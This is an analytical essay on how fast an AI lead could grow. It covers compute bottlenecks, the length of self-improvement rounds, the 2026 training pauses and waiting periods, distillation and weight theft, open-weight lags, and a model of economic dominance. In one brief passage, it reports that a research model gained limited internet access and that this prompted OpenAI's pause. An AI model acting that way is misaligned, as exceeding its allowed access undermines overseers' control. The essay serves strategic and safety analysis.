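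Acceleration can also stop long before research gets near the ceiling, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose the two kinds of diminishing returns behind the growth exponent are λ = 0.8 (researchers getting in each other's way) and β = 0.3 (ideas getting harder to find). With equal weights, the exponent starts at 1.1 whatever ρ is, and at ρ = 0 it stays there. At ρ = −0.2 it drops below 1 once AI labour has grown about 13-fold, and at ρ = −0.5 it does so before AI labour has tripled. After two rivals with equal chips have both passed that point, the capability gap between them shrinks.

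### What four laboratories' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to estimate how well labour can replace compute by looking at how much of each AI companies buy. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by buying far more of it per employee, labour and compute are probably good substitutes. If the mix barely responds to prices, companies probably need both. The data covered 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

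Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages go up by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour can make up for missing compute if σ is above 1, but eventually can't if σ is below 1.

They ran the analysis twice. In the first version, they assumed that researchers need computing power in general and estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily. In the second, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models and estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would produce no progress.

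The two versions give different answers because they price the same purchases differently. The first uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell sharply over the decade, so in that version companies were buying more computing as it got cheaper. The second uses the price of one experiment at nearly full scale, which rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. In that version companies were paying more and more for something they couldn't do without.

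The second estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no research compute figures for individual companies. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but adjusting for model size reversed its result, which should not have changed if raw compute were what mattered.

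Whitfill and Wu also derive what an explosion would require in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, labour's share of λ must alone be larger than β. With equal weights, counting only that share cuts the growth exponent in the earlier example (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4) from 1.2 to 0.9. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

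### Whether compute would bite early or late

Epoch AI has argued that compute would stop a software explosion early. It knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) put σ for labour and capital at 0.7, which implies a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thought complementarity that strong would end the explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

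Tom Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), calculates that a ρ of −0.4 would cap research at about six times today's speed. Davidson accepts that this would rule out a fast explosion, but doubts that manufacturing is a good guide to AI research. The manufacturing studies cover changes of roughly a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would multiply AI labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

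Davidson also expects the bottleneck to ease with time. Long-run studies tend to find values of ρ closer to 0 than short-run ones, perhaps because firms need years to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AGIs might reorganise in days or weeks. There may also be several routes to better AI, and some, such as building better tools around an existing model, need few large experiments.

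Another argument against a compute limit is that better algorithms reduce the compute that research experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many tests at a given level of capability. On this argument, both inputs grow together, so a fixed supply of chips no longer caps self-improvement.

But experiments may have to grow with the largest models. If efficiency doubles and the company uses the gain to train a more capable flagship model, an experiment at a fixed fraction of the flagship's size uses as many chips as before. The number of useful experiments therefore depends on how small they can be while still predicting results at full scale. If researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, running smaller experiments doesn't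 change the conditions for an explosion as long as the fraction stays fixed. It would help a great deal if AIs kept getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller experiments.

Davidson points out that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Algorithmic progress didn't slow. I think this is good evidence against a σ of zero, but companies were hiring throughout, so a milder bottleneck is still possible.

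Davidson's other main argument is that the implied ceilings are too low to believe. Economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson finds anything below 10 implausible because abundant labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. Davidson bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

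Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion largely unaffected. That unaffected period is shorter than "early stages" suggests, because the table above shows a threefold difference between the results for those two values once labour has grown a thousandfold. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

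Experiments could settle much of this. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. It could also check how often improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. But the second test needs enough compute to train a frontier model, so only a few organisations could run it, and they might well keep the results secret.

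Anthropic's recent record doesn't settle the matter either. METR saw no obvious bottleneck, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Research compute is separate from training compute, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has every reason to buy more research compute when its researchers become more productive. Accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half.

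Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a rival that can't get more chips for research would need 3.5 times the labour to double its pace. If it could double its research compute as well, it would need only twice the labour.

### What models can check for themselves

AI also needs data, and some kinds are much easier to get than others. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The program can run tests on code or check a mathematical proof line by line. An AI can write new problems, attempt them and learn from the results without waiting for anyone.

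Some of this work directly improves AI development. According to Whitfill and Wu, the Google DeepMind agent AlphaEvolve discovered algorithms in 2025 that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. A computer can confirm such a gain by timing the algorithm. The supply of data that can be checked this way is practically endless, but producing it uses chips, so for code and proofs the shortage of data largely becomes a shortage of compute.

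Other data has to come from the real world. A hundred thousand AI biologists could design better trials and run more of them in parallel, but they couldn't make cells grow faster. A company needs actual users to learn what its users want. An AGI could train drones against a simulated air defence system, but if the simulation is wrong about how the rival's radar crews behave, more training won't reveal the error. Ord adds that existing training data leaves out much of what people know but can't easily put into words.

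Ord suspects that performance may plateau where no program can reliably score the result. Even unlimited computing efficiency might then leave an AI short of human level in some fields. The available measurements provide little evidence on this because they lean towards tasks that are easy to check. Lorica cautions that much of METR's evidence on Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. METR's best-known measure, the length of computer task that an AI can complete, has a similar limitation. Ord points out that an AI with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable on that kind of task but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

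AI research is fairly easy to check, since researchers can test whether a new training method produces a better model. A lack of real-world data therefore probably restricts self-improvement less than it restricts what an operator can do with the resulting AI. A leader might pull far ahead in programming and hacking while its lead in drugs or missile defence grows only as fast as real-world trials allow.

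Researchers also don't know how much past progress came from better data. They could find out by training old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data. If people wrote or graded much of the data that mattered, an AI doing all the research would have to replace their work too.

### Why each round takes time

A new model has to finish training before it can help build the next one. The growth equations leave out this delay and treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI became slightly better every second and immediately used the gain. Ord calls the length of one cycle of training and building the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a vertical asymptote is possible.

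If every round of self-improvement takes at least one month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year, and twelve finite gains, however large, add up to a finite total. To reach infinite capability by a fixed date, an AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, which is possible only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a month and so on would take one month in total, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on would go on forever, because that series has no finite sum.

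If the rounds of self-improvement shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, capability reaches an asymptote even if each round adds only the same small amount. If they don't, there is no asymptote, even if the gains grow extremely fast from round to round.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. They range from seconds for an AI rewriting the software tools around it, to months for a better method of pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data), to decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements. Human review also lengthens generation times if people insist on testing a model before they let it work on its successor.

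A minimum time for each round of self-improvement doesn't necessarily stop the gap between rivals from widening. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each round adds the square of the current level, so that it rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. If every round takes three months and the leader is three months ahead, the leader goes from 3 times as capable as its rival to 7, 43 and 1,807 times, even though capability never becomes infinite in finite time.

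Ord finds it more plausible that each round multiplies capability by a roughly constant factor. Growth would then speed up while the rounds get shorter, become a fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches its limits. The gap between two rivals on this path would widen in the first phase, hold steady in the second and close in the third.

The capability gap between leader and follower depends on the shortest time a round of self-improvement can take. If each round doubles capability and takes one week, a three-month lead becomes a gap of about 8,000 to 1. If rounds take longer than the lead, the leader is ahead only part of the time. With six-month rounds and the same three-month lead, the leader has the better model for three months, then the follower finishes an equally good one and they are level for the next three.

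### The pauses of 2026

Companies deliberately lengthened some of these rounds in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model.

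Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) gives this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but thinks it is slightly too low. The delay has so little effect in the group's model because Anthropic's other research continues, so the training run can use six more weeks of ideas when it starts.

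Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period, whose wording Häggström (2026) reproduces in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. This rule acts on the generation time directly, so its effect builds up over successive rounds. Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay:

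| Waiting period | AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations separate today's models from a critical level of capability. If all work stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would take 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half that because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from one model, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation.

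### Which side a limit holds back

A limit that applies equally to everyone slows the race and usually shrinks the capability gap that a given lead produces. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and each round of self-improvement doubles capability. If a rule that both rivals obey lengthens the shortest possible round from one month to three, the leader is still three months ahead, but it is only twice as capable as the follower instead of eight times. The follower also has more time to see what is happening before it has to decide whether to attack.

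A limit that applies only to the leader shrinks its lead. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would shorten a three-month lead by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would erase the lead and put the leader about five weeks behind. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. At that rate, a 60-day rule that bound only American companies could use up between a third and two-thirds of their lead. Lifland thinks a safe slowdown would take many years, so it would probably need an international agreement.

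A leader can limit this loss by making its pause conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which a company stops training, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if its rivals don't follow. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had followed, which companies tend not to do well.

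The gap widens when only the follower is short of an input. Suppose the follower has half the leader's chips and ρ is −0.5. With unlimited AI labour, the leader's research can run at four times today's pace and the follower's at twice, so the leader's time lead grows by about a month every month. The follower could steal the leader's best model and have equally good AI researchers the next day, but it would still have only half as many chips for testing their ideas.

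## How rivals catch up by copying, theft and trade

In the two-rival example, each side made all its own discoveries. In practice, a follower can get some of the leader's progress in several ways without repeating the work.

| Channel | What the follower gets | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | An idea, and evidence that it works | Secrecy |
| Training on the leader's outputs | Some of the finished model's skills | Blocking the follower's access, or not selling the model |
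| Stolen weights | The finished model | Better security |
| Spies and hired staff | Methods, including which ones failed | Vetting, higher pay, fewer people who know |
| Purchased services | AI labour running on the leader's chips | Refusing to sell, or limiting use |

### What followers have copied so far

Even a leader that publishes little helps its rivals by showing that something can be done. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

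But the leader reads its rivals' papers too, and it can usually outbid them for staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Even a follower that understood everything about a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

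A follower can save more by training its own model on answers from the leader's model. Developers call this distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and called this the core of the companies' development strategy (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

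"Core" may be too strong. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the six, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy everything they needed. The accusers also have a stake, because Anthropic competes with these companies and the agencies want to protect America's technological lead.

Epoch AI's weakly held estimate is that training on a leader's outputs reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though less than tenfold. This copying doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. The size of the model being trained matters more. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored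 28.9%. Copies may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model typically has to learn by trial and error, so the follower still needs its own training environments and the chips to run them.

A tenfold disadvantage in compute is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If copying made a follower's compute four times as effective, this disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold. That would help the follower a lot, but the leader's research programme would still be faster.

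Developers may be able to block direct copying fairly easily. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that it is harder to stop companies from buying other people's conversations with a model. To prevent such copying completely, a leader would have to stop selling access to its best model.

A follower that stole the leader's weights would have the whole model at once, without a training run. It could run as many copies as its chips allowed and train them further. It wouldn't get the leader's data or training methods, although the stolen model could help it work some of them out.

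The accusations of 2026 concern copied outputs, so they don't show that anyone has stolen a leading model's weights. But even if no thefts were reported, that would be weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and the victim may not notice.

### Kokotajlo's argument about hoarding

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected the arrival of advanced AI to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People who cited this forecast argued that trade and theft would keep the leading projects close together, as they had the industrial powers. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the forecast but not the conclusion.

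Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as those 30 years did, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

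The historical claim is open to dispute. Kokotajlo imagined sending the Germany of 1939 back to fight the world of 1910. One commenter replied that its tanks would run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 couldn't supply enough.

Kokotajlo then used a toy model to show how a project could build such a lead. Each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish or hoard them, and everyone can use the published ones. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries in total. If having more ideas speeds up research, its hoard also grows fastest.

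Leaks, spies and sales would pass some of the leader's hoarded technology to rivals, but Kokotajlo expected these to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still work at their usual pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology in the country because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought secrets would be easier to keep in an AI project than in a whole economy, and gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

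In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. He had mistakenly treated a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in time. Suppose two identical cars accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, when two projects hoard all their ideas, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its lead in time does not.

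Real projects also use public research, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind pushing both cars. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, its rival gets most of the same benefit. The leader's distance ahead still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks greatly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader has 300 ideas its rival lacks and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is then three years ahead. If faster public research lets the rival gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. The leader would need 3,000 ideas that the rival lacks to stay three years ahead.

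Kokotajlo concluded that this effect makes a decisive advantage unlikely when many projects share in the progress, which is nearly the opposite of the original conclusion. But the correction applies to the lead in time, and the leader in the example still has 300 ideas that its rival lacks. When a commenter asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas instead, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, a lead of a few months could be enough for dominance if the leader acts within those months.

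The result also depends on how much of the progress is public. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. Once AGIs do most of the research inside a few companies, the public share of progress could fall well below 90%, because AGI researchers don't need to publish to advance their careers.

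### Whether a project that trades outgrows one that hoards

Christiano objected to the original post that a leader who hoarded its technology would lose its lead. Companies let others use their technology because the income pays for more research. A project that refuses to sell has less money than its competitors and falls behind in compute. And if its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could grow just as powerful by selling products.

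Suppose AI companies that sell their technology double their spending on compute every year, while a project that hoards its technology has a fixed budget. If they all start with the same amount, each company has eight times as much compute as the hoarder after three years. The hoarder would need much better ideas to make up for that.

Kokotajlo replied that investors or a parent company could support a project for several years, as Google's parent did with DeepMind, which was losing roughly a billion dollars a year at the time. But Kokotajlo conceded that in an economy growing that fast, backers who could afford the leading project one year would be poor by comparison the next.

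A government can get around this problem by letting its AI companies trade, taxing them, and spending the money on a project that shares nothing. The project's budget then grows with the economy. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically until it could win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. This applies to governments like A and B, so his objection is mainly a reason to doubt that a private company could dominate by keeping its technology to itself.

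Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suggested that companies could also sell access to an innovation without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies do much the same when they sell a model's answers but keep its weights. However, the distillation campaigns show that rivals can learn a good deal from the answers.

### The fast follower

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that recursive self-improvement could secure America's lead over China. Parker Whitfill, whose estimates of the compute bottleneck appear in the previous section, doubted this. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower that gets hold of GPT-8 can use it to train GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill concluded that the follower would then lead, having spent far less on research.

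The second part of this conclusion is stronger than the first. OpenAI had GPT-8 first, so by default it also finishes GPT-9 first. The follower overtakes only if it moves faster from then on, for instance by buying more chips with the money it saved. But if the follower can catch up every time a new model comes out, the leader will find it hard to earn back what it spent on earlier models.

People who replied to Whitfill expected the leader to keep its best models for its own research. It could sell weaker general models, very capable but narrow ones, or products its AI has made. If doing research with AI takes a lot of compute, the leader could also release a strong model but limit how much outsiders can run it. OpenAI already hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, so that competitors can't train on them.

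Withholding a model doesn't stop rivals from reaching the same level on their own. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an openly released Chinese model also had strong abilities of this kind. Withholding Mythos Preview gave the defenders a head start of a few months.

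Kokotajlo expects leaks to stop once AIs do all the research. In an exchange with Tom Davidson about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, he pointed out that no human would then know the important secrets. A rival couldn't place a human spy among researchers who are all AIs, and Kokotajlo thinks it wouldn't be hard to stop the AIs from leaking. A leader with better AI should also be much harder to hack.

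Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline but suspected that they account for only a small part of how technology spreads, and that selling and publishing matter more. Davidson also asked why copying shouldn't speed up as much as invention. Someone copying a technology starts with clues, such as the product itself, and would have AI help too.

Kokotajlo accepted this for rivals with equally good AI. But in the fast takeoff of *AI 2027*, when the leader's AI makes research 100 times as fast, a project six months behind does not yet have AI at the level of the best human researchers. By the time that project has taken apart and copied one of the leader's products, the product is probably obsolete. Copying helps most when the follower is close behind.

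I find Kokotajlo's point about spies more convincing than the point about leaks from AIs. A company with no human researchers still has people who own it, guard it and give its AIs orders. If the AGI is obedient, an intruder who can pass for one of them might be able to get the company's secrets by asking the AGI for them.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest followers to measure, and the best of them are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as each major open-weight release on a general index of capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

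Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI has its own general index, and its *Open-weight models* lists results for narrower skills, including reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks with public questions to those with private questions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI.

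| Ability measured | Date (2026) | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | December | 3 | Raschka |
| General | May | 4 on average since January | Epoch AI |
| Various, public questions | – | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various, private questions | – | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking | July | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Hacking | October | 6 to 7 | Barry |
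| Furniture assembly | September | About 7 | Epoch AI |

The difference between scores on public and private questions suggests that some open-weight models score well partly because they were prepared for well-known tests. If so, Raschka's estimate of three months may be too short.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But AISI made these comparisons before any open-weight model had matched the big jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April, so they don't show a steady trend.

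The lag also depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes similar earlier cycles, in which open models closed in on GPT-4 before newer closed models pulled ahead.

All these figures measure what scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both sides move along the same curve at the same speed, but otherwise they can differ. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The public frontier had risen by at most 45 points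 in the previous 177 days. If open-weight models improve at that pace, they will need at least four months to gain the missing 31 points, while the backward-looking gap is three months.

Comparing public models also misses how long the leader has a model before releasing it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader uses a model internally for two months before release, and a follower matches it three months after release, the follower is five months behind. Followers may have unreleased models too, so they may be closer than they look. The two delays cancel only if both sides hold models back for equally long.

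A leader whose best model speeds up its own research has a growing reason to keep that model to itself. It could keep selling weaker models while its unreleased ones improved. The lag between publicly released models would then stay at three months, or even shrink, while the leader's actual lead grew.

### When copying beats compounding

Suppose the follower has fewer chips, so its own research moves it along the curve at half the leader's speed. To stop the time lead from growing, it has to make as much progress from copying as from its own research. If it makes more than that from copying, it catches up. Copying alone can bring it level with the leader but not past it.

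If progress is accelerating, the capability gap can widen even when the time lead doesn't. Suppose the doubling time falls from six months to one month. The follower then has to cut a three-month lead to two weeks to keep the gap from widening. In general, copying, theft and trade narrow the gap only if they shrink the time lead by a larger percentage than the doubling time falls.

By this standard, diffusion has probably been falling behind lately. Epoch AI estimated the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Meanwhile, METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled. A three-month lag means a 1.8 to 1 gap in effective compute at Davidson and Houlden's earlier rate, and a 3.2 to 1 gap at twice that rate.

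The slower channels also have a minimum delay, because the follower still has to train its own model. AI might shorten training runs, but the leader would benefit from that too. Stolen weights avoid this delay because the model is already trained. The faster self-improvement becomes, the more a follower's chances of catching up depend on theft, or on the leader's willingness to sell access to its best model.

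A single theft doesn't help for long, though. A follower whose research still moves at half the leader's speed immediately starts falling behind again, and it would have to steal the newest model at least every two months to keep the time lead under two months.

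## How fast software gains become factories, chips and output

A lead in software turns into industrial or military power only as fast as the leader can build factories. If the leader's AGI designs a better chip, robot or missile, someone still has to build the factory that makes it. A rival that steals the AI model has the same problem, because it can copy the model in a day but needs longer to build a chip plant.

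### Construction, power and parts

A chip plant takes an estimated 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on AGI and economic dominance. A three-month lead is at most a tenth of the time it takes to build a chip plant. If both rivals start building as soon as their AGIs tell them how, the leader's plant opens three months before the follower's.

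A finished data centre also needs electricity. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double what they use now, as Kitson reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). The IEA also warns in the outlook that AI is straining power grids and the supply of equipment. It counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, according to Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). That is roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than everyone there now uses at peak times, according to a summary of the outlook by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

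The slides in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) plot delays of between two and six years for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including power stations, storage and data centres, are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Some American developers are generating their own power from gas instead of waiting, but turbines are also in short supply. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that turbine orders for data centres rose 70% in 2025.

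The IEA projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the electricity use of AI data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, doubling about every three years. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of AI software at about six months.

These forecasts don't assume that anyone has an AGI. An AGI could plan construction better and direct robots that work all night. Some delays also aren't physical. Sytsma cites a report that a chip plant takes twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan. A government that feared for its survival could waive permits and take turbines from other customers. An AGI could also get more out of existing factories, for example by redesigning a product so that a car plant can make it.

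Tom Davidson guesses, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), that physical capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) would double in about a year once AGI exists, which would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. At that rate, a three-month lead gives the leader only about 1.2 times the follower's physical capital. If software capability doubles every month, the same lead gives the leader eight times the follower's software capability.

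### Sytsma's three gaps

Sytsma asks when a gap of 1.2 to 1 would grow into a decisive economic advantage, a lead that feedback keeps widening until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance. This differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because a country could be far richer than its rival and still be unable to conquer it.

The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower:

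- The technology gap, x, compares how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
- The deployment gap, z, compares how much labour each side has per person, counting its AIs as workers.
- The hardware gap, h, compares the chips, data centres and power that each side has for running AIs.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two sides are level, 0.7 is about 2 to 1, and 4.6 is 100 to 1.

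Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace people in every task. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the leader's advantage in income per person equals its advantage in technology multiplied by its advantage in labour per person. For example, a leader with twice the productivity and three times as much labour per person has six times the income per person. If capital builds up slowly, its income per person is only 3.5 times as high at first, because the extra workers have to share the existing machines.

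Three equations describe how the gaps change, with time in years:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(0, z − h)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The notation is Sytsma's, so λ, β and ρ have different meanings here than in earlier sections. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start. They widen the gaps for between 3 and 24 months and then fade, after which the other terms determine what happens.

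In the technology equation, λx determines whether the gap closes or widens by itself. If λx is −0.14, copying halves the logarithm of the gap every five years, so 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1. If λx is positive, better technology helps the leader improve faster than the follower can copy. At 0.1, the gap squares about every seven years, so 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1. Ord's A log A case follows the same pattern, which has no asymptote. The β term adds what the leader learns from using its AIs widely. It contains the smaller of z and h because the leader can't learn from AIs it lacks the hardware to run.

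In the deployment equation, ρ is how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and λz is how fast the follower catches up in deployment. The last term holds deployment back when deployment outgrows the hardware. In the hardware equation, μ is how strongly a higher income pays for more hardware, and λh is how fast the follower catches up in hardware.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
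| λx, technology feedback | −0.30 to 0.50 | Obsolescence of past research (lower end), estimates of a software explosion (upper end) |
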